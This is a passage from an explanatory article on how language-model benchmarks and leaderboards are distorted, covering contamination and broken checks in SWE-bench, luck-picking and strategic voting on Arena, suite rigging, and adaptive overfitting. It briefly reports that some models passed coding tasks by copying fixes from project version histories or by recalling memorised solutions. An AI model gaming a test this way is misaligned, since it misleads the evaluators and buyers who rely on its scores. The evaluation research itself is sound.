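Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point at which the model starts to do better than r. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is noise. θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power, which was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

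The researchers then trained every model on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The lead shrank to 0.5 points on both and was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved a lot and newer ones much less, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar material. Computing power still predicted the models' scores closely, so the extra training had not simply made them all equal.

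Memorised test items could also have produced the original lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the model does not see a list of options, and the grader checks which answer it rates as the most likely continuation. Newer models had almost no lead in this format, but they led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had mainly become better at multiple choice. Their lead on MMLU also nearly disappeared without the multiple-choice format.

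Later work extends the result to models that developers trained specifically for mathematical reasoning. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, first trained each model on a single example with a known answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Before this extra training, specialised versions of one 7-billion-parameter model scored 27 points higher on average than the original. Afterwards, the gap almost disappeared. A version trained on the output of a much stronger model kept an advantage, so some of the specialised training had taught more than familiarity with the task.

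Equal preparation has practical limits. In an early version of their paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) note that evaluators may lack the computing power or suitable data, and that they would struggle to correct for practice on a developer's private data. Scores also depend on which data the evaluator chooses. When Wang and Heckel prepared one model with different sets of worked solutions, its score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points. Their method avoids this dependence on the choice of data, but the evaluator must still be able to train the model, which isn't possible with many commercial models.

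### Cheating or learning

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider practice on the test task to be malpractice. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and it became a normal way to prepare. They think evaluators should give every model the same amount of practice on the test task, because evaluators cannot reliably detect or prevent it.

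The comparison works well for a race, where only the result matters, but a benchmark score is supposed to predict performance beyond the test. Training a model to fix bugs does help a company that wants bugs fixed. But people read MMLU as a test of knowledge, and much of the newer models' advantage was skill at multiple choice. A buyer who wanted a more knowledgeable model would have been misled, even though the developer had broken no rule.

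How far the gain extends beyond the test depends on how narrowly the developer trains. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested this with more than 500 models. The researchers took the practice questions that come with benchmarks, searched a collection of web pages for similar text, and trained models on the closest matches, after filtering out passages that overlapped with the test items. These models needed only 35% to 55% as much computing power to match strong baselines. Choosing text to match the ten benchmarks in the evaluation gave the best scores on them but weakened the models' broader abilities. When the researchers matched text to 39 other benchmarks instead, the models remained competitive on the original ten. A developer that trains for a wide range of tests may therefore produce a generally better model than one that concentrates on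 a few prominent ones.

Uneven practice also helps explain why benchmarks disagree about which model is better. Zhang (2026) reports that across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the average agreement between rankings was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that rankings become more consistent when all models receive identical preparation. They still recommend ordinary testing for models that are ready to use. A company that will adapt a model to its own work should compare models after equal preparation, but one that will use a model as sold needs to know how it performs without that preparation.

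### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is an example of a benchmark affected by both contamination and faulty items. Released in 2023, it contains 2,294 real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the old code, but not the checks that its repair must pass. Some of those checks rejected correct repairs, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the items and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete such tasks as a key part of one of the risk levels in the company's safety framework, so the scores mattered for safety assessment as well as marketing.

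By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Changing the harness alone can shift a score by more than that. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which a different harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and another model's by up to 15.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the checks required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one problem required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix failed if it gave the function any other name. In another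 18.8%, the checks required extra work, such as fixing three bugs when the description covered only one, and 5.1% had other faults.

These faults make scores too low by causing correct repairs to fail. They affect about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that repaired every other bug but could not guess the hidden requirements would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

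Seeing a test's problems in training inflates a model's score, most of all on problems whose checks require details missing from the description. A model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the function name that the checks require. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of Django that had introduced it.

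OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so from the problem's identifier alone. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems each model had seen.

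Faulty checks and exposure to the benchmark during training can together make a weaker model outscore a stronger one. Suppose a model that was not trained on the benchmark solves 92% of the 418 sound problems and none of the 82 faulty ones, for a score of 77%. A weaker model that solves only 88% of the sound problems but has memorized fixes for 31 faulty ones scores 79.8%. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

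### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, built by the data company Scale AI. In its launch announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Scale AI promised harder and more varied tasks, resistance to contamination, and code that models had not yet seen. When OpenAI questioned models about the new benchmark, it found fewer and milder signs of exposure than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

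The best score on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) broken, and software engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

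The faults in SWE-bench Pro distort scores in both directions. Many checks are too strict, as before, but others are so incomplete that unfinished repairs pass. The engineers chose incomplete checks as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Lenient checks cannot fully explain the 80.3% score. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks are sound. Even if the best model solved all of those and every task with lenient checks, it would reach only 75.3%. It must have passed at least another 5% of the tasks despite other kinds of faults, or at least 3.6% by the agents' lower count. A model can sometimes guess a hidden requirement from the style of the surrounding code, but it can also remember the requirement or find it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which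 ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. The audit does not separate these explanations from real improvement in programming, which may still account for most of the 57-point rise.

### OpenAI as competitor and auditor

OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, and its judgement helped decide which one the industry used. In the first audit, OpenAI examined only problems that o3 had trouble with, so it was likely to find faults that had lowered its own model's score. It was unlikely to find checks that accepted bad repairs, because o3 would usually have passed those. The second audit started from the whole public set and found such checks.

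There are still good reasons to take the findings seriously. OpenAI reported the first signs of contamination in its own model and publicly reversed its recommendation within five months. Chen and colleagues independently found extensive recall on SWE-bench Verified, and the outside audit of SWE-bench Pro also found a large share of broken tasks, though a smaller one.

Ganhotra mainly objects that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either audit, so outsiders cannot recalculate scores using only the sound tasks. He also points out that developers kept reporting scores they knew to be doubtful. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a SWE-bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorisation. Anthropic took more care with Claude Opus 4.7. According to *SWE Atlas*, the company screened its SWE-bench results for signs of memorisation and excluded the flagged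 problems from its headline scores.

Developers have also begun to publish scores on tests that only they can see. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement reports a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The announcement gives no competitors' results on this benchmark and does not explain what the tasks are or who checked them. Keeping the tasks private protects them from accidental leaks, but buyers have to trust the developer that the score is meaningful.

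## How developers climb leaderboards without a better model

Visitors to a preference leaderboard type whatever they like, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, so there are no fixed questions for a model to memorise. The best-known example is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that consumers, investors and technology companies treat its rankings as credible evidence of quality.

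### From votes to ratings

A model's share of votes won is a poor basis for a ranking, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a rating and predicts votes from the difference between two ratings. If A's rating is a and B's is b, then:

P(a voter prefers A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

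Equal ratings mean a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a 100-point lead means 64%. A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C. The program rates A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of votes between them, even if no vote has compared the two directly.

The method works only if the votes are a fair sample of how the models compare and a chain of comparisons links every model to every other. It also assumes that if model A beats model B, A will tend to beat the models that B beats. Because the program estimates all the ratings together, votes on two other models can change A's position.

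### Picking the luckiest variant

Suppose a developer privately enters 27 equally good variants of a model, and each rating has a standard error of 8 points, roughly what 1,900 votes against similar opponents would give. The highest of 27 normally distributed errors is, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above zero, so the best-scoring variant will be rated about 16 points too high on average. The average excess is 4.5 points with two variants, 12 with ten, and 18 with 50, so the first few variants add the most.

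If the developer releases only the top scorer, it gets this bonus over a rival that entered once. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, except that the developer does the selecting.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed that some developers had the opportunity to do this. They combined records of 2 million votes with a sample of live comparisons they collected between January and March 2025. In that sample, they found 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. They also found ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Another 16 Meta variants on the separate image leaderboard brought the company's total to 43.

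In a small live test, two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The 17-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary noise, but a developer that could choose which score to keep would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Each version was slightly better on some internal benchmarks, so a developer could have picked the one that voters liked without having a better model overall.

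Singh and colleagues' simulations are less useful for estimating the size of the advantage. They give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The estimated gain therefore depends almost entirely on how much the researchers assume the variants' scores differ.

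Private testing also gives a developer more of the public's prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

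### The operator's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed both the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. LMArena had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could enter several variants if there was capacity. It had also helped Cohere, the AI company where many of Singh's co-authors work, test nine unreleased models in early 2025. On the training experiment, LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as its grader and no human votes. The objection is fair, because ArenaHard scores may track Arena ratings closely across ordinary models but less closely for a model trained on Arena data.

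LMArena estimated that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives 14 points for the same case, so there is little disagreement about the effect of luck. The bigger disagreement is about variants that really differ. LMArena argues that any large gain must then come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is true if "better" means preferred by Arena's voters. But the Aya-Vision-32B test suggests that a developer can gain many places by choosing between models that are about equally good on its other tests.

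LMArena also argued that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. This answer disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, because a developer can test dozens of variants and release the one that scores highest. The unpublished scores would also help outsiders judge how reliably a developer builds good models.

New votes reduce the bonus, but how quickly depends on whether the operator keeps the old ones. Pooling 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones cuts an 11-point bonus to 6.6 points, while using only the new votes removes it at once.

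### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard, and users were puzzled because they found it no better than lower-ranked models. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the ranked version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one available to users. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model (quoted in Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, added the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard and tightened its rules.

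More votes would not have corrected this ranking. The rating may have been quite accurate, but it belonged to a model the public could not use. It is unclear whether Meta chose that version because it scored best among the 27 variants. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could show how many variants Meta tested but not how many points it gained from the testing.

Arena's rules are now stricter about substitution than about selection. The April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires developers whose models appear on the leaderboard shortly before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different. That version also let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for tests of public models.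 The later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* no longer includes this option.

Both versions still allow developers to test several private variants and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and setting a strict limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Arena instead labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. The policy does not specify how many votes are enough or require Arena to discard the earlier ones. Arena can choose to discard them, as it did in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only that month's votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

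### Entering the same model twice

A developer can also benefit from luck without private testing by publicly entering several near-identical models and advertising whichever ranks highest. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

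To estimate the effect on a realistic leaderboard, Hays and colleagues treated Arena's published ratings from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. They simulated new votes, with about as many per pair of models as Arena had, and added one to five copies of each model in turn. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, such as the one for coding, and for models whose ratings were close to those of several others.

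These gains come from simulations that assume voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The two identical Aya-Vision-8B models provide some limited live evidence for the same effect.

Hays and colleagues propose that each developer should rank its own models before seeing the scores. If a model then outscored one that its developer had ranked higher, the operator would lower its rating to match the other model's. Suppose two copies of a model score 1492 and 1508. If the developer ranked the first copy higher, both get 1492. If it ranked the second higher, both keep their scores. Either way, the developer's best score is that of the copy it chose in advance, so the extra copy doesn't help.

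The proposal can lower a good model's rating if the developer guesses wrong about which of its models is better. A developer may also have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. If it mainly wants to win among open-weight models, it may rank its open-weight model above a stronger closed one, so that a poor result for the closed model by chance can't lower the open one's rating. Hays and colleagues suggest ignoring the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to separate its models with confidence.

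### Strategic votes, entries and prompts

Because a preference leaderboard is public, it can be manipulated in other ways. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) examined these using about 100,000 public LMArena votes on 55 models. The study added manipulated data to this fixed set and recalculated the ranking, but tested nothing on the live site.

Some models rose by as many as 20 places with up to 10,000 strategic votes. Votes on matchups that didn't include the model being promoted also helped, because they changed its rivals' ratings. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes, but models already in second to fourth place were harder to move.

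Strategic prompting can raise a model's overall rating even when every voter picks the better answer. If a model is unusually good in one language, for example, a developer can submit many prompts in that language. The largest gain from this method was 15 places, as when prompts in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th. Adding ten copies of a carefully chosen different model also produced gains of up to 15 places, though one to seven was more typical. Combining the two methods moved one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models moved more than ten.

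The live leaderboard for text is much larger, with over 5 million votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the manipulation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes, so an effect that took 10,000 votes in their data might take about 500,000 there. Arena's specialised leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the researchers' dataset. The study's main voting results also assume that the manipulator knows which models wrote the answers. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operator has filtered out attempts to make models reveal their identity and limited how often the same prompt can count since July 2025.

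Even without manipulation, the ranking of two models can depend on which other companies choose to take part. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models from the real data, some of the remaining models moved by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random explained only some of these shifts.

### Training on part of a suite

Developers can also target leaderboards that combine many fixed datasets. Buyers mostly see the overall ranking, so a developer may be able to come first by training on only some of the datasets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates, for each model, the smallest number of datasets on which a perfect score would put it in first place. It uses real scores for the 57 subjects of MMLU and the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows the result for the median model under four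 ways of combining scores.

| How the leaderboard combines scores | MMLU (22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 subjects (28%) | 13 tasks (54%) |
| Median score | 23 subjects (40%) | 12 tasks (50%) |
| Pairwise majority (at least matches each rival on half the datasets) | 29 subjects (51%) | 12 tasks (50%) |
| Average win rate against the other models | 44.5 subjects (78%) | 22 tasks (92%) |

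An average score is easier to raise than an average win rate because large gains on a few datasets can make up for weakness on the rest. Suppose a model scores 60% on each of 57 subjects and the leader scores 70%. The model is 570 points behind in total and gains 40 with each perfect score, so perfect scores on 15 subjects put it ahead. An average win rate ignores the margin of each win. If the same model ranks 11th of 22 on every subject and the leader always ranks first, the model needs perfect scores on 52 subjects to overtake it.

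These figures are hypothetical and assume an unusually successful developer. In practice, training on leaked data may raise scores by less, and may damage performance elsewhere. With five MMLU subjects or fewer, about three of the 22 models could rank first by average score, but only one could by average win rate, presumably the existing leader.

A model's average win rate depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues attribute Arena's vulnerability to extra entries to this dependence. A rule that makes narrow training less effective can therefore make it easier to manipulate rankings by adding entries. HELM, the project that supplied the MMLU scores, switched one of its leaderboards to average scores in 2025, partly because win rates depended on the set of models.

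### When competition makes models alike

Developers who compete on the same leaderboard may also end up building similar models. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study this with a mathematical contest. Each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, and tries to maximise:

(average chance of beating a rival, weighted by capability) − (cost of investment)

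The outcome depends mainly on which capabilities each developer finds easy to improve. If all developers turn investment into capability in the same way, the contest has a stable outcome in which they all build models with the same strengths. If they differ enough, they can specialise. In one example with two developers, each gets four times as much improvement as its rival from investing in its own speciality, and each invests only in that speciality.

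A leaderboard's weights can still lead developers to build similar models when they work in very different ways. In another example, one capability counts for 65% of the result, and the two developers improve it through different kinds of investment but end up with almost identical profiles.

Models can also reach similar overall ratings while keeping different strengths. In the contest, this happens when further investment brings diminishing returns and developers that are behind in a capability can still improve it.

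Raman and colleagues then looked for these patterns in Arena data on 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's gap with the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its gap with the 50th-ranked model shrank by 66%. Developers improved most where they were behind, and each additional 10 points of weakness was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement in later releases. Some differences lasted, such as Cohere's relative strength in creative writing. These observations do not show that the leaderboard caused the convergence, since developers may have learned from one another or responded to the same customers.

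Small distortions matter more when models' scores are close together. When Hays and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2026, Arena's top model won only 58% of votes against the 20th, a lead of about 56 points. If the models in between were evenly spaced, the 16-point bonus from picking the luckiest of 27 variants would lift a model about five places.

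## What each round of testing reveals to the developer

A private test set hides its items from the developer, but each score the developer gets back carries a little information about the right answers. On a 500-item test, a score can take 501 values, so it conveys at most about 9 bits. Separate results for every item would convey up to 500 bits. A developer that submits often enough can combine the information from many scores to get a higher one without improving its model.

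### How repeated scores leak the answers

Machine learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle, ran into this problem long before language models did. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the usual format, in which teams train on public data and repeatedly submit models. A public leaderboard ranks the teams by their best accuracy so far on a fixed hidden dataset.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how someone with no ability at the task could climb such a leaderboard. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no items and a participant submits 1,000 sets of random answers. About half will score above 50% by luck. The participant keeps those and answers each item the way most of them did. The majority vote adds up their slight advantages, while the random errors mostly cancel out. The combined answers would score about 61%, yet the participant would get only 50% on new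 items.

The false gain is roughly proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of items. Kaggle limits how often teams can submit, and it picks the winner using a second set of items whose scores stay hidden until the end. It also rounded scores to five decimal places, but the rounding would have to be coarser than about 1.6 percentage points to interfere with this attack on 4,000 items.

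### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose giving participants less feedback. Their method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's best published score by more than a fixed margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again, so the participant cannot tell a slightly better submission from a much worse one.

If a submission must beat the best score by at least one point to change the published score, that score can rise at most 100 times, however many submissions arrive. The participant therefore has few results to adapt to. Random guessing also stops working, because each lucky submission raises the score the next one must beat.

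The error of a leaderboard is the largest gap, at any stage, between the published best score and the true performance of the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the Ladder's error is at most of the order

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

When participants attack an ordinary leaderboard, its error is at least on the order of √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. With 4,000 items, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies this expression by 10 and the corresponding expression for the Ladder by about 1.13. Both expressions omit constant factors, so they show how the error grows but not how large it is. No method can bring the error below the order of √(log k / n), even if participants ignore the feedback.

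The Ladder needs a lot of items to be precise, because halving its error bound takes eight times as many, ignoring the logarithm. Hardt (2017) added randomness to the method in *Climbing a shaky ladder* and improved the bound's dependence on the number of items, n, from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. Halving the bound then takes about 5.7 times as many items.

In exchange, participants lose some feedback, because the leaderboard doesn't show small improvements even when they are real. In the version Blum and Hardt recommend for real contests, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If two versions of a coding model get different results on 10% of 500 bugs, that margin is about 1.4 points, so the new version must fix at least eight more bugs than the old one before its score changes.

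Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of a Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions. A few of the top ten changed places, but the differences could have been due to chance. The contest had shown little sign of overfitting, so this result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm, but it doesn't show that the contest needed it.

A participant with several accounts weakens the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Private variants on an AI leaderboard could have the same effect. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that compares each submission with the score at every rank, regardless of who sent it.

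The Ladder protects the answers to particular items, but it does not hide what kind of task the test uses, so it cannot prevent training on the test task.

### A game between evaluator and developer

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses this second kind of leak as a game. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and the developer may know others. A task can be anything from a single prompt to a whole benchmark. The evaluator moves first by publishing a scoring rule and a method for choosing tasks, which may be random. The developer sees both and builds its model. The evaluator then draws the tasks and publishes the score.

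The developer wants the highest published score, while the evaluator wants the model to perform well on average across all tasks in F, weighted by their importance to society.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to train the model on anything outside it. For example, a developer might divide its training effort between bug repair and security review, with the model's performance on each equal to the square root of that task's share of the effort. If the published test covers only bug repair, the developer puts all its effort there. The model scores 1 on bug repair and 0 on security review, for an average of 0.5. An even split would have given about 0.71 on each.

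Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed published set can guarantee the best outcome when it leaves out some of F. This is a worst-case result, meaning that for any such set there is some collection of missing tasks that makes the developer's choice bad for society. If the missing abilities improve along with the tested ones, the published test may do no harm.

Random hidden tasks give the developer a reason to train more broadly. In the example, a developer that considers bug repair and security review equally likely to come up will divide its effort evenly. The evaluator doesn't need to have a security task, as long as the developer thinks it might. But secrecy can push the developer's training beyond what the evaluator already tests only if the developer knows of relevant tasks that the evaluator lacks.

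The benefit also depends on how closely the developer's expectations match what society needs. Truong and colleagues call the resulting loss "misalignment": the best average performance the developer could have achieved across F, minus the performance of the model it built. In a single round with one hidden task, they show that:

misalignment ≤ 4B × (distance between the developer's expectations and society's weights)

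B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a single task. The distance is the share of the developer's expectations that would have to move from one task to another to match society's weights. If the developer in the example puts the chance of a bug-repair task at 80%, the distance is 0.3. The developer then puts 94% of its effort into bug repair, and its average performance falls from 0.71 to 0.61. The bound is not useful in this case because it allows a loss of up to 1.2, while scores run only from 0 to 1.

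### How quickly secrecy wears off

Leaderboards test repeatedly, and in the repeated version of the game the developer sees the tasks after each round. If the evaluator uses k tasks in each of t rounds, then:

misalignment ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + |F|)

Here |F| is the number of tasks in F. The developer starts with the right expectations, which the proof weights the same as |F| earlier observations. After it has seen kt tasks, a share kt / (kt + |F|) of its expectations rests on what the evaluator has tested. If the evaluator keeps testing the same narrow range, the developer gradually learns to train for that range.

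Misalignment cannot exceed B, because no two models differ by more than B on any task. The bound is therefore informative only while kt is below a third of |F|. The table shows the bound for |F| = 1,000.

| Rounds completed | 10 tasks per round | 50 tasks per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04B | 0.19B |
| 6 | 0.23B | 0.92B |
| 7 | 0.26B | above B |
| 33 | 0.99B | above B |
| 34 | above B | above B |

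The guarantee lasts six rounds with 50 tasks per round and 33 rounds with 10. In both cases, it runs out after the developer has seen about 330 tasks.

But smaller rounds give noisier scores. If tasks are pass-or-fail and a model passes half of them, the standard error is 7.1 points with 50 tasks and 15.8 points with 10. In a single 10-task round, chance could easily hide a true lead of ten points. Averaging several rounds would help, but only if the developer leaves the model unchanged between them.

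The formula gives an upper bound on misalignment, so it does not predict that a test becomes useless after six or 33 rounds. Since two models differ by at most B on each task, a tighter version of the same proof gives 2B instead of 4B, which extends the guarantee to 19 rounds with 50 tasks and 99 rounds with 10. A developer that sees only scores would learn more slowly than one that sees the tasks. But the guarantee assumes that the developer knows every task in F and starts with the right expectations. Without those assumptions, misalignment could be above the bound from the first round.

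In Truong and colleagues' simulation, misalignment stayed far below the bound. They estimated eight underlying skills from 48 models' answers to 13,542 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They then created a pool of 400 tasks, but the evaluator knew only 90 of them, which covered four of the skills. Over 200 rounds, misalignment stayed within about 0.006, even with 32 tasks per round. The bound for the last of those rounds is about 3.8B, nearly four times the possible maximum. One reason for the difference is that the simulated tasks share a few skills, so training for one task also helps with others.

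When the evaluator kept adding weight to neglected tasks, misalignment rose at first and then fell. Truong and colleagues use this to suggest how many tasks to reveal per round, by minimising the sum of two costs:

σ²/k + k / (ρ|F| + k)

The first term is the noise in the score, where σ² is the variance between tasks. The second bounds long-run misalignment, where ρ is the share of the evaluator's task mix that changes each round. With ρ at 0.01, the formula gave about 10 tasks, while 3 worked best in the simulation. With ρ at 0.1, it gave about 12, while 34 worked best, though many other values did almost as well. The formula also gives equal weight to a unit of noise and a unit of misalignment, which few evaluators would have reason to do.

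Secrecy can also make a score a worse guide to what users want. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models played the strategic actors. When benchmarks switched to private test sets, the gap between scores and user satisfaction narrowed on most benchmarks but widened on a few, depending on which abilities the private portion rewarded. Evidence from real benchmarks is scarce, since only four of the 60 in Akhtar and colleagues' saturation study had private test data.

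### Two image benchmarks after a decade of reuse

The theory of leaking scores suggests that ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, should have been very unreliable by 2019, because researchers had been tuning models on the same public test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets the same way as the old ones. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 images from the photo site Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and paid crowdworkers to check them under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same source as the original set.

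| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Fall (points) | Rank, original to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 to 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 to 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 to 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 to 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 to 64 |

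Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues had to work out whether the models had overfitted to the old images or the new images were harder. They reasoned that overfitting should have hurt later models most, because those came from more rounds of tuning on the same test set. But the later models lost fewer points, and the order of the models hardly changed. For each extra point a model scored on the old test, it scored about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

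Recht and colleagues also recovered almost exactly the original ImageNet accuracies when they used only the easiest of their candidate images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, even though they had closely copied the original process. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) had already found no overfitting from tuning on the CIFAR-10 test set.

The finding that later models lost less depends on how one measures the loss. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's did not quite double, so in relative terms the best model lost more. The models' ranking does not depend on this choice of measure, so it is the stronger evidence. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, concludes that someone who wanted to do well on the new test should have kept making small gains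 on the old one.

### What 120 Kaggle contests showed

New test sets take a lot of work to build, but Kaggle already had a second set of scores for every contest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compares the public scores that participants could see with the private scores that Kaggle revealed at the end of each contest. It covers 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

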